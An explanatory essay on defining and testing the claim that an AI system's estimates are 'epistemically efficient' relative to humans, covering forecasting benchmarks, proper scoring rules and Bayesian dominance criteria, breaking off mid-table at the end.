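# Epistemic efficiency relative to humans: defining and checking the claim that a system's estimates are at least as good as ours

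## What the claim says and what it is used for

When two parties estimate the same things, the first is epistemically efficient relative to the second if the second cannot tell in advance whether the first's estimates will be too high or too low. An estimate here is a probability or a number reported for an uncertain quantity. The idea comes from writing on AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want, where the comparison is usually between a very capable machine and humanity. The definition also applies between people, so an expert can be efficient relative to a novice.

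Eliezer Yudkowsky named this property epistemic efficiency on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and alignment. He defines it in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*: "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates (within a domain)." A domain is a class of questions, such as chess positions or next month's share prices.

His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, cannot know that number exactly, so its estimate will be off. But we should not expect the estimate to be 10% too high. If our reasoning led us to expect that, the system could presumably follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate before reporting it.

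The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ hydrogen atoms. Suppose the system reports 1.1 × 10⁵⁷ and, after seeing the report, we still expect the true number to be 1.0 × 10⁵⁷. Then we have a correction that the system missed, so it is not efficient relative to us on this question. If instead, for all we know, the true number is as far above the report as below it, we have no correction to make, and the system is efficient relative to us even if the report later turns out to be 30% wrong. An error of any size counts against efficiency only if we could have predicted its direction beforehand.

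So the claim falls a long way short of omniscience. It is still more demanding than it sounds. Yudkowsky points out that it requires the system to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. If the truth sometimes lay among the hypotheses that we can entertain and outside those that the system can, we would out-predict it there. (A sister notion, instrumental efficiency, concerns actions: a system has it when its choices serve its goals at least as well as the best strategy we can think of.)

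Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "relative efficiency" to stress that a predictor can be far from perfect and still be efficient relative to your abilities. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within a domain, if "Bob can't predict any of the ways Alice is mistaken". The surrounding passage makes clear that they mean the direction of Alice's errors, as before. Taken literally, the wording is too strong, because Bob can predict that Alice's hydrogen count will be off by at least one atom.

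The supplement also explains that being somewhat better than us is not enough for efficiency. A moderately stronger chess player will beat you in most games but still blunder now and then, and you will be right to call those moves blunders. The gap has to be much wider before a bad-looking move makes you doubt your own reading of the board. It is that wide between most people and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and between Carlsen and the chess program Stockfish.

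This seems right for chess, but it needs a qualification as a general account of efficiency, because the definition doesn't require a gap in skill. Anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is efficient relative to everyone else on that question, even though no one is more skilled at predicting the toss. On hard questions, efficiency usually does require a wide gap, because there are many ways to go wrong and a rival of similar ability will spot some of the mistakes.

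### The argument it serves

The idea is mostly used to answer arguments that an advanced AI will believe or do X because of Y, where the listener can see that Y is a mistake. Yudkowsky replies that if you can see the mistake, so can the AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives an example in which aliens with millennia more science than ours estimate how much hydrogen is in the Sun. Someone objects that hydrogen atoms are very light, and that the aliens will probably overlook this and guess about 10% low. The objection is silly when stated this plainly, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that many plans for outsmarting a superintelligence have the same fault, since even a human adversary would see them coming. A reader commenting on the Arbital page applied the point to film robots who cannot understand love or self-sacrifice. A system that was efficient about human behavior would not have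 this blind spot, because the whole audience can predict the error.

The reply holds only for systems that are efficient in the domain at issue, and the definition of efficiency doesn't identify which systems those are. An AI that is superb at chemistry but poor at guessing what voters want may well make mistakes about voters that any pollster could predict.

Yudkowsky also used the notion to classify systems. Some people had suggested that large corporations are already superintelligences and as serious a threat as machine ones. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects this, partly on the ground that corporations are not epistemically efficient relative to humans. The possible exceptions are a very few firms that run well-subsidized internal prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and even those only in limited domains. A company's share price often rises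 just after it fires a chief executive or drops a policy that outsiders had known for years to be a mistake. Strictly, this is a failure of action, so it bears more on instrumental efficiency. But it is hard to believe that nobody can improve on a company's estimates when many outsiders could have told it what it was getting wrong.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to this use in the comments on the Arbital page. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. He took the property to mean roughly being smarter than humans in every way, whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. He argued that neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value changes in kind when "some" becomes "every", and that the only change is that humans find it harder to do anything useful. He concluded that efficiency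 is enough to support many interesting conclusions, but almost none of them require it. If anything, he thought, assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and he was willing to assume efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this, writing that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". He still defended it as very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and cited market prices and game-playing programs as understandable precedents. Efficiency also gives a short answer to people who predict that such a system will make visible mistakes, and it is one of several ways to distinguish an important superintelligence from a corporation. He also said that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

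That last step doesn't follow, because the page he was defending says that the chess programs of the time were far stronger than any human but still made moves that a person might rightly suspect were errors. They were efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to humanity. Superhuman performance therefore implies efficiency only relative to a weak enough benchmark, which is close to what Christiano was saying.

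Christiano seems to be right on the main point, and Yudkowsky's own framework supports him. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI that was efficient relative to humanity as a whole, in both its estimates and its choices, could use any tactic that a person can come up with and foresee any that a person has already devised. But an AI could also have these abilities without being efficient. In the hydrogen case, we can answer the person who expects the aliens to forget that hydrogen is light by supposing only that the aliens know it is. We don't have to suppose that their estimates are free of predictable bias on every question in astrophysics. A system can also be dangerous while being far from efficient. One that could design new weapons but had a crude model of human beings would make predictable mistakes about people and still be a serious problem.

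Full epistemic efficiency matters especially when we want to act on a system's estimates without adjusting them. It means that we could not usefully adjust the estimates on any of the questions where we intend to rely on the system. A looser claim that the system is clever doesn't establish this.

### Tools for stating it exactly

Stating the claim precisely requires a few ideas from probability and forecasting. Suppose a forecaster estimates each morning the probability that the sky will be blue, and one day she says 80%. She deserves more credit if the sky turns out blue than if it turns out gray, but we still have to decide how much credit to give her in each case.

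The obvious way to reward a forecaster, paying her the probability she gave to whatever happened, encourages her to exaggerate. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the book's supplement, considers this scheme. If she believes the probability is 80% and says so, she earns 0.8 on eight days in ten and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.68. (The page's figure of 0.64 omits the 0.2 payments.) If she says 100% instead, she earns 1 on eight days and nothing on the other two, an average of 0.8.

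A proper scoring rule is a way of grading under which she does best, in expectation, by reporting the probability she really holds. Yudkowsky and Soares favor the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. It has the further advantage that the total comes out the same whether one asks about the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. A simpler proper rule is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over questions. Lower is better. With a true chance of 80%, the forecaster can expect:

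| Reported probability | Score if blue | Score if not blue | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

In general, if the true chance is p and she reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the outcome, which she cannot avoid, and the second is the penalty for reporting something other than p.

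Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. For example, if she gives a blue sky an 80% chance on 50 mornings, the sky should be blue on 40 of them. She can achieve this with little information. In a town where the sky is blue on four mornings in five, she would be perfectly calibrated if she said 80% every day without looking outside.

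Conditional expectation is the average value of a quantity given some piece of information. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5. If you learn that the roll was even, the average becomes 4, because only 2, 4 and 6 remain. A predictable error is a non-zero expected difference between the truth and the estimate, given what the humans know and the estimate itself. If our forecaster says 80% and you can see that the sky is gray, your conditional expectation for "blue" is 0, and her predictable error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

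The definition uses an expected difference because "direction" is ambiguous. Suppose a quantity has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 11, so its average is 2. If a system reports 2 as the average, we know beforehand that its figure has a 90% chance of being too high. We still can't improve on it, because the 90% chance of being too high by 1 is balanced by the 10% chance of being too low by 9. For a reported average, the test is therefore whether the expected difference is zero.

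### Three readings of "at least as good as ours"

More loosely, the claim is that the system's estimates are at least as good as ours. People can mean quite different things by this.

One possible meaning, that the system is more accurate every time, is useless as a standard wherever luck plays a part, because even a forecaster who knows the exact chances can fail it. On the mornings with an 80% chance of blue, she says 80% and an overconfident rival says 100%. Whenever the morning is blue, he scores 0 and she scores 0.04, so he beats her on four questions out of five.

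They might mean that the system is more accurate on average. By that measure she wins, by 0.16 to 0.20. Average accuracy is worth measuring, but a system can do well on it despite faults that everyone can see. Suppose a system's estimates of cattle weight are always exactly 2% high, while farmers miss by 10% in either direction. For a 500 kg ox, the system estimates 510 kg and the farmers estimate 450 or 550. The system is more accurate on every animal, but any farmer who has noticed the pattern can divide its estimate by 1.02 and get the exact weight.

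Or they might mean, as Yudkowsky does, that the system is never predictably wrong. The cattle system fails this test even though it beats the farmers every time. The forecaster who always says 80% passes relative to people who are shut indoors and know only how often the town has blue mornings, but fails relative to anyone standing at a window.

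## Settling whose estimates, which questions and what information

A claim of efficiency must settle several things, including whether the people checking a forecaster have a window, and published comparisons often leave them open. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports that Wei and colleagues reviewed many comparisons between human and machine performance and found systematic shortcomings in how researchers had set up the human side.

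### The people

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with AI bots on 99 questions about future events. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of the ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be luck (one-sided p = 0.247). But in the individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. So the bots had roughly caught up with the Pros as a team, but clearly not as individuals.

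The choice of machines needs to be specified just as carefully. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' lead over the ten best bots had shrunk to 0.26 points in the following season. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points.

The choice between experts and the public can also reverse the result. ForecastBench is a running test that compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101. That beat the public but lost to the superforecasters, who scored 0.081. (AI systems have since closed this gap.)

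Even "the public" is ambiguous, because there are several ways to combine a crowd's answers into one estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the public a Brier score of 0.1450 on one set of questions using the median answer, and 0.1586 using the mean. A system that scored 0.150 would therefore lose to the crowd's median but beat the same crowd's mean. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post complained that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd's median, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That complaint is fair if we want to know who is more skilled, but the crowd is the right benchmark if we are deciding whether to rely on the system instead.

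These contests measure accuracy, but efficiency also depends on the benchmark. A system can be efficient relative to each member of a group but not relative to the group as a whole, because the members can pool their information. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin and look only at their own, and a system says there is a 50% chance that the coins match. Neither can improve on that estimate alone, but if they tell each other what they saw, they will know the answer.

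This is why it matters whether the people in the benchmark could talk to each other. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone, and did so once, in July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest here, but the objection is sound: its forecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Arbital asks for the most demanding version, in which the benchmark includes any human institution. (A market price would be one example.)

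The claim also has to specify what tools the humans have. The If Anyone Builds It supplement says that you shouldn't expect to find, "unaided", better chess moves than Carlsen's. With the chess engine Stockfish on your phone, you could find plenty. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a benchmark of people without computers would leave out almost everyone who would check a system's estimates in practice.

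Letting people consult rival AI systems makes the standard much stricter still. In Metaculus' spring tournament, the top two bots together did better than the top bot alone. If that wasn't luck, anyone with both bots' forecasts could have improved on the top bot's, so the top bot wasn't efficient relative to a person with access to the second best, however well or badly that person would have forecast alone.

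### The questions

The questions that a system handles well are not always the ones we would expect. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices, and takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. The first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions came later.

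Questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" seem to be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the experts its author spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, even though it equals or beats top humans at ordinary forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients need probabilities spread over several outcomes or a range of numbers. The ForecastBench results therefore shouldn't be read as results about forecasting in general, though none of this is a reason to distrust them.

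Whoever picks the questions can strongly influence the result, since a developer can choose ones its system handles well and a critic can choose ones it handles badly. The safest course is to fix a source of questions beforehand and draw from it at random. Metaculus did roughly this when it sampled the Pros' questions from those it was about to put to the bots.

Critics may choose questions after seeing the system's estimates, as long as the answers aren't yet known. Someone who looks back over 100 fair coin tosses can pick out the 50 or so that landed heads and say that 50% was too low for all of them, but this doesn't show that the estimates were bad. Critics who choose before the answers arrive are using their knowledge as the definition allows. If they can't expect an error on any single question, they can't expect one on a subset either, however they choose it.

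A system that is right only on average has no such protection. Suppose it puts a party's chances 10 points too high in rural seats and 10 points too low in urban ones, with equal numbers of each. Its errors cancel nationally, but a critic who asks only about rural seats will find a predictable error every time. Critics should therefore be free to choose questions late, but the system's owner should not, because quietly dropping the questions it did badly on would make a bad system look good.

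### The information

If a system gives a 30% chance that I have a key in my pocket, and I can feel the key there, I can predict the system's error with certainty. Everyone knows many facts like this that the system has no access to, so the claim that a system is efficient relative to all humans on all questions, whatever they know, is trivially false.

One fix is to give the system and the humans the same data. This tests how well the system reasons, and it is the natural choice if we want to know whether the system overlooks things we would notice. It is hard to do completely, because people can't write down everything they have learned from experience.

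The other repair is to let each side keep what it has, and to leave out questions on which somebody holds private facts. This is closer to what a user cares about. A doctor deciding whether to adjust a system's diagnosis will use what she saw when the patient walked in, whether or not anyone typed it into the machine. If she can improve the diagnosis that way, the system isn't efficient relative to her, though it may be efficient relative to a colleague who has only the file. (A claim about doctors at the bedside would therefore have to keep such facts in.)

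A system can meet the definition even if it has information that the humans lack. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a startup, Mantic, that feeds its AI paywalled data. That might be unfair in a contest of skill, but it doesn't help the humans predict the system's errors.

Equal information does not guarantee efficiency either. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent market price, which the superforecasters also saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined models that the benchmark's organizers had run with and without that price. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% earns about 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A person with no forecasting skill could have done better by submitting the price itself, which would have scored 70.93.

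A fair comparison also depends on when each side's information ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with a prediction market whose final price reflects news up to the moment the answer arrives, while the models knew nothing after their training ended. The paper therefore also used the last price from before each model's training cutoff. The opposite mistake is to test a system on past events whose outcomes it may have come across. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many papers claiming to match superforecasters on such tests admit to these leaks.

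### Before or after seeing the estimate

Let Y be the truth, q the system's estimate and H what the humans know. If the humans judge before they see the estimate, efficiency requires only that E[Y − q | H] = 0, meaning that the expected error is zero given what they know. If they judge afterwards, it requires E[Y − q | H, q] = 0, meaning that the expected error is zero whatever the estimate is.

The first condition is much too easy to meet. Imagine a system that forecasts fair coin tosses by choosing 0% or 100% at random. Before we see a forecast, we can't tell whether it will be too high or too low, and the expected error is zero. Once we see a forecast of 100%, we know that it is too high by 50 points on average. This terrible forecaster therefore meets the first condition but fails the second.

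Letting people see the estimate also stops mere disagreement from counting against the system. You might think an event has a 30% chance, see that the system's estimate is 70%, and conclude that it probably reflects something you don't know. If you then change your own estimate to 70%, you have no correction to offer. Anyone who plans to act on an estimate will have seen it, so this is the version that matters in practice.

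Metaculus kept bots and Pros from seeing each other's forecasts. This was right for a contest, because it stopped the bots from copying. A test of efficiency would instead show the bots' forecasts to the Pros and ask for corrections. It would have to give the Pros a reason to look for errors, because any system will look efficient if people accept its estimates without checking them.

### What the number reports

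Suppose the cost of repairing a flooded house is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median cost be $10,000 and the standard deviation of the logarithm be 1. The cost is then 10,000 × e^Z, where Z follows the standard bell curve, with density proportional to e^(−z²/2). To find the average of e^Z, we multiply this density by e^z, which gives e^(1/2) × e^(−(z−1)²/2). The second factor is the same bell curve moved one unit to the right, so the area under it is unchanged, and the average of e^Z is e^(1/2), or about 1.65. The mean cost is therefore about $16,500.

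If the system reports the median, $10,000, its estimate is correct, because half of all bills are higher. A reader who mistakes this figure for the mean will wrongly think it has a predictable error of $6,500. If the system reported the mean instead, about 69% of bills would be below it, and a reader expecting the median would wrongly think the estimate was too high.

So the test has to fit the type of summary the estimate gives. For a mean, the humans' expected difference between the estimate and the truth should be zero. The same test works for a probability, which is the mean of a quantity that is either 1 or 0. For a median, the humans should think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below it. For a 90th percentile, they should give a one-in-ten chance that the truth is higher.

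The grading rule must also fit the question. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows how misleading the grades can be otherwise, using 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. The other two each gave the same number every day.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
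|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist wins on absolute error, although he knows nothing. Reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median is less than half the mean. If the statistician uses the same knowledge to report the median instead, the average absolute error falls to 0.86, which is lower than the pessimist's.

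Gneiting concludes that we must either tell forecasters the grading rule in advance or ask them for a particular summary and grade it with a rule that suits that summary. Asking for a "best prediction" does neither. This applies to both the humans and the system. If one side reports medians and the other means, comparing their scores doesn't show whose estimates are better.

### How large an error counts

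No real system has an expected error of exactly zero. A system that rounds to whole percentages will fail this standard when compared with anyone who can justify an estimate of 80.4%. Arbital's examples allow for this because the hydrogen error is 10%, and a second example concerns 10% changes in share prices within a month. Someone who could predict a 1% error, or a price change over ten years, would not contradict them.

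A tolerance set in fixed units, such as percentage points, is easy to check, but it treats errors that change a decision the same as errors that don't. Suppose a town evacuates if the chance of a flood is above 10%. If the system estimates 50% and the right figure is 55%, the town evacuates anyway. If the system estimates 8% and the right figure is 13%, the town fails to evacuate when it should. Both errors are 5 points, and both add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. When we know which decision the estimate will serve, it is better to count only the errors that would change it. For very small probabilities, a ratio may work better. An insurer that mistakes a 1 in 1,000 risk for a 1 in 10,000 risk is off by less than a tenth of a point, but would charge only about a tenth of what it needs to cover claims.

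Before looking at results, we should also decide how large a gap to tolerate. Metaculus' 95% interval for the bots' average score against the Pros in spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −4.87 if they gave the true answer a 60% probability when the Pros gave it 63%. Someone who accepts a gap of that size may call the two teams equal, but someone who needs them to be within 2 points can't, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

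### A claim with every blank filled

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people were in the human comparison group, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. A claim of efficiency needs those details and others. The following statement may well be false, but it is specific enough to test. Most of its design comes from the Metaculus tournament, except that here the Pros can see the bots' forecasts.

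> The system is the median probability from the ten bots that scored best on a separate set of Metaculus questions. The domain is the yes-or-no questions that Metaculus draws at random from its next seasonal tournament. The benchmark is a team of ten Metaculus Pros, who may talk to each other and research each question for three days. They may use search engines and ordinary software, but no AI forecasts other than the system's. Both sides may use anything public at the moment the bots submit, and a question doesn't count if a Pro holds private information about it. The Pros then see the system's probabilities and, before any answers are known, name any group of questions whose probabilities they think are too high, or any group whose probabilities they think are too low. The claim is that, for every group the Pros could name, the expected share of "yes" answers is within 5 percentage points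 of the system's average probability for that group.

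## More accurate on average, or never predictably wrong: the Bayesian criteria

Real forecasters misread evidence and cling to old opinions, which makes it hard to see how the possible standards of accuracy relate to each other. So suppose for now that the system and the human both reason perfectly. Each is an ideal Bayesian, who starts from a prior (the probabilities held before any evidence comes in) and revises it by the rules of probability on everything they learn. They also share the same prior, so their estimates differ only when they have learned different things. (If the priors differ, we have to say whose expectations we mean by "expected accuracy"; Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, uses those of the person deciding whom to trust.)

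Let X be the truth, A the system's estimate and H the human's estimate. Both estimates are means, which on a yes-or-no question makes them probabilities. K stands for everything the human knows. We could then require any of the following:

- (a) A is closer to the truth than H on every question.
- (b) A's expected score is at least as good as H's under one chosen proper scoring rule.
- (c) A's expected score is at least as good as H's under every proper scoring rule. This is forecast dominance.
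- (d) The human cannot predict A's error: E[X | A, K] = A.

Nobody can meet (a). The others get stronger down the list, and efficiency is (d).

### Closer to the truth every time

Suppose a die lands on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll estimates 3.5 and misses by 1.5. Someone who has learned that the roll is even estimates 4 and misses by 2. The second person's estimate is further off, even though she knows strictly more than the first and has reasoned perfectly from true information.

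Learning a true fact that leaves some doubt always makes a perfect reasoner less accurate on some question, so her result was not just bad luck. If we ask both of them for the probability that the roll was even but not a 2, he says 1/3 and she says 2/3, and the answer is no. In general, suppose the fact has prior probability f and the actual state of the world has prior probability w. The claim that the fact holds but the world is in some other state is false, yet learning the fact raises the claim's probability from f − w to (f − w)/f.

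Christiano makes a similar point in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he calls the standard "totally unachievable". He replaces it with a condition on what an observer would believe after learning about both sets of estimates, which resembles (d).

### A better average score

Comparing average scores under one scoring rule is sensible if we have one use for the estimates and the rule reflects that use. If we have several uses, whether the system or humans score better can depend on the rule we choose.

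Suppose it rains on half of all days. On one day in five, Nora knows for certain whether it will rain, and on the other days she says 50%. Omar says either 75% or 25% every day. Both are calibrated. We can grade their forecasts by the Brier score or by the logarithmic rule (using natural logarithms, with the sign reversed so that lower is better). We can also give the forecasts to a market trader who will lose $1,000 of stock if it rains and she hasn't covered it. The table shows how much more the trader spends or loses per day, on average, than if she had known the weather.

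| Measure (lower is better) | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| Trader's extra cost, if covering the stock costs $500 | $200 | $125 |
| Trader's extra cost, if covering the stock costs $100 | $40 | $50 |

When a cover costs $100, it is worth buying at any chance of rain above 10%. Omar's forecasts never go that low, so with them the trader would cover her stock every day. Nora tells her which days are certain to be dry, so she can skip the cover on those days. When a cover costs $500, the trader needs to know whether rain is more likely than not, and Omar tells her that every day.

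Neither forecaster has made a mistake here, and neither is being penalized for bad calibration. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, showed that any proper score splits into a measure of calibration and a measure of refinement, which is roughly how far the forecasts move away from the base rate. Nora and Omar are equal in calibration. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) points out that refinement under one proper rule need not move with refinement under another.

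### A better score under every rule

Forecast dominance doesn't depend on which proper rule we choose. There are infinitely many proper rules, but we don't have to try them all. For yes-or-no questions, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes each one as a weighted mixture of simple rules, one for each cost of taking a precaution. The last two rows of the table are examples of these simple rules, and the Brier score weights all costs from zero up to the full loss equally. One forecaster therefore dominates another if the trader would do at least as well with the first forecaster's estimates whatever the covers cost. Neither Nora nor Omar dominates the other.

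For calibrated forecasters, a short calculation shows what dominance requires. The scoring rules suited to a mean all have the form

φ(X) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(X − q),

where q is the estimate, φ is a convex function (one that curves upward, like a bowl) and φ′ is its slope. Setting φ(z) = z² gives the squared error. If the forecaster is calibrated, X − q averages zero for each value of q, so the last term disappears on average and the expected penalty is E[φ(X)] − E[φ(q)]. The first part is the same for everyone. The better forecaster is therefore the one with the larger average φ(q), and since φ curves upward, that average grows as the estimates spread out. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, proved that one calibrated forecaster dominates another exactly when the first one's estimates are more spread out in this sense for every convex φ.

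If two forecasters are both calibrated, the one whose estimates are more spread out is better, provided they are more spread out by every measure. Neither Nora's nor Omar's estimates meet that condition, because Nora's are sometimes 0% or 100% but mostly 50%, while Omar's are never 50%, 0% or 100%.

David Blackwell had worked on the same problem for experiments in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One signal is a garbling of another if we could produce it by adding random noise to the other, without looking at the truth again. A blurred photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page. Blackwell's theorem, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates in current terms, is that every decision-maker prefers the first signal to the second exactly when the second is statistically indistinguishable from a garbling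 of the first. Both conditions are also equivalent to the first signal leading to more spread-out beliefs.

DeGroot and Fienberg applied this to weather forecasters. They call forecaster A "sufficient" for forecaster B if randomizing A's forecasts could produce forecasts that match B's record on both rainy and dry days. Among calibrated forecasters, the best always says 0% or 100% and is always right, while the worst gives the base rate every day.

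This is a strong way to be better than someone. If a system dominates us and we must act on either its estimates or ours, we should use the system's, whatever our purpose. But we can often look at both.

### No predictable error

Criterion (d), E[X | A, K] = A, allows for that option because it applies to people who judge after seeing the system's estimate.

Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, arrived at the same condition from economic forecasting. He pointed out that "calibrated" is ambiguous when the forecaster and the person checking the forecast, whom he calls the examiner, have different information. He therefore called a forecast calibrated from the examiner's point of view if it matches what she would conclude from her own information together with the forecast.

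An ideal Bayesian who knows everything the human knows is bound to satisfy (d). The proof uses the law of iterated expectations, which in words is this: if you average a better-informed person's estimates over all the cases that you can't tell apart, you get your own estimate. If I know only that a die landed on an even number, and you saw the roll, your estimate will be 2, 4 or 6, and these average to my estimate of 4. Now let J be everything the system knows, and suppose that J includes K. The system reports A = E[X | J]. Since someone who knows J also knows A and K,

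E[X | A, K] = E[ E[X | J] | A, K ] = E[A | A, K] = A.

The middle step replaces the system's expectation by A, and the last one holds because anyone who has seen A knows what it is.

It is also easy to prove that (d) implies (c). Suppose the system reports the probability a and the human's own estimate is h. If (d) holds, then given the report and everything the human knows, the chance of "yes" is exactly a. Under a proper rule, no report has a better expected score than the true chance, so h cannot be expected to score better than a. This holds on every such occasion, and therefore on average, for every proper rule. The same argument applies to any number the human might produce after studying the system's report, so (d) rules out useful corrections as well as better initial estimates.

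For squared errors we can say exactly how much better the system must be. Write the human's error as the system's error plus the disagreement between them:

X − H = (X − A) + (A − H).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E(X − H)² = E(X − A)² + E(A − H)² + 2E[(X − A)(A − H)].

The human knows A − H once she has seen the system's estimate. Under (d), the expected value of X − A is zero given anything she knows at that point, so the last term is zero, and

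**E(X − H)² = E(X − A)² + E(A − H)².**

An efficient system's advantage in squared error therefore equals the average squared disagreement, so an efficient system that often disagrees sharply with us must be much more accurate than we are. We can measure the disagreement before any of the questions are answered, because it depends only on the two sets of estimates. Suppose the squared disagreement averages 0.12 and the human's Brier score is later found to be 0.21. The system's score should then be 0.09, apart from chance. If its score is 0.12 and chance doesn't explain the difference, the system isn't efficient, even though it was much more accurate than the human.

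### A system that wins by every rule and still needs correcting

Suppose each question has a yes-or-no answer, and yes and no each have a prior probability of 50%. The system gets a signal that is right 90% of the time, and the human gets one that is right 70% of the time. Given the true answer, the two signals' errors are independent.

The system reports 90% for whichever answer its signal favors, and the human reports 70% for whichever answer hers favors. Both are calibrated. The system's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090, and the human's is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210.

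The system also dominates the human. If we flipped its signal at random one time in four, the result would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. That is the human's accuracy, so her signal has the same relation to the truth as a garbled copy of the system's. By Blackwell's theorem, anyone who had to choose one of the two signals should choose the system's, whatever decision they faced.

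If the human sees the system's report before answering, and the two signals are independent, she can combine them by multiplying their odds. The odds are 9 to 1 for the system's answer based on its signal, and 7 to 3 for the human's answer based on hers. When the two answers agree, the combined odds that they are right are 63 to 3, a probability of about 95.5%. When they disagree, the odds for the system's answer are 27 to 7, a probability of about 79.4%.

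| | Share of questions | System's probability for its answer | How often that answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's signal agrees | 66% | 90% | 95.5% |
| Human's signal disagrees | 34% | 90% | 79.4% |

The system passes (c) but fails (d). On a third of the questions, the human can tell that the system's 90% is more than 10 points too high, and on the rest that it is about 5 points too low. The two errors cancel on average, so the system looks calibrated to anyone who ignores the human. Someone who uses both signals gets a Brier score of 0.084 and could make money betting against the system.

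The identity fails as well. The two estimates differ by 0.2 when the signals agree and by 0.6 when they don't, so the average squared disagreement is 0.66 × 0.04 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.149. If the system were efficient, the human's score would be this plus the system's 0.090, or 0.239, but she is more accurate than that, with a score of 0.210.

An improvement from 0.090 to 0.084 is small, and for many decisions it makes no difference. If we act on the more probable answer, we'll follow the system every time, because even at 79% its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But a surgeon who operates only when she is at least 85% sure of a diagnosis would operate at the system's 90% and hold off at 79%. The human's weak signal would change her decision in about a third of the cases in which the system's estimate alone would lead her to operate.

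Averaging the two estimates can also hide the human's contribution. The average gives 80% for the system's answer when the signals agree and 60% when they don't. Both figures are too low, and the resulting Brier score is 0.113, worse than the system's alone. (DeGroot and Fienberg noted that the average of two calibrated forecasters' estimates need not be calibrated.) A company that tried averaging and saw its results get worse might wrongly conclude that its human experts had nothing to add, when their signals, properly weighted, would improve on the system's estimates.

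### Why dominance misses the correction

Blackwell's order compares each signal with the truth separately. In the example, it depends on how often the system is right (90%) and how often the human is right (70%). Whether the human can correct the system depends instead on how often she is right when the system is wrong.

We can see this by keeping both accuracies fixed and changing only how the errors overlap. In each row below, the system's Brier score is 0.090, the human's is 0.210, and the system dominates.

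| How the errors overlap | Signals disagree | System right when they disagree | System's score plus squared disagreement | Best score using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human is right whenever the system is wrong | 40% | 75% | 0.258 | 0.075 |
| The errors are independent, given the truth | 34% | 79% | 0.239 | 0.084 |
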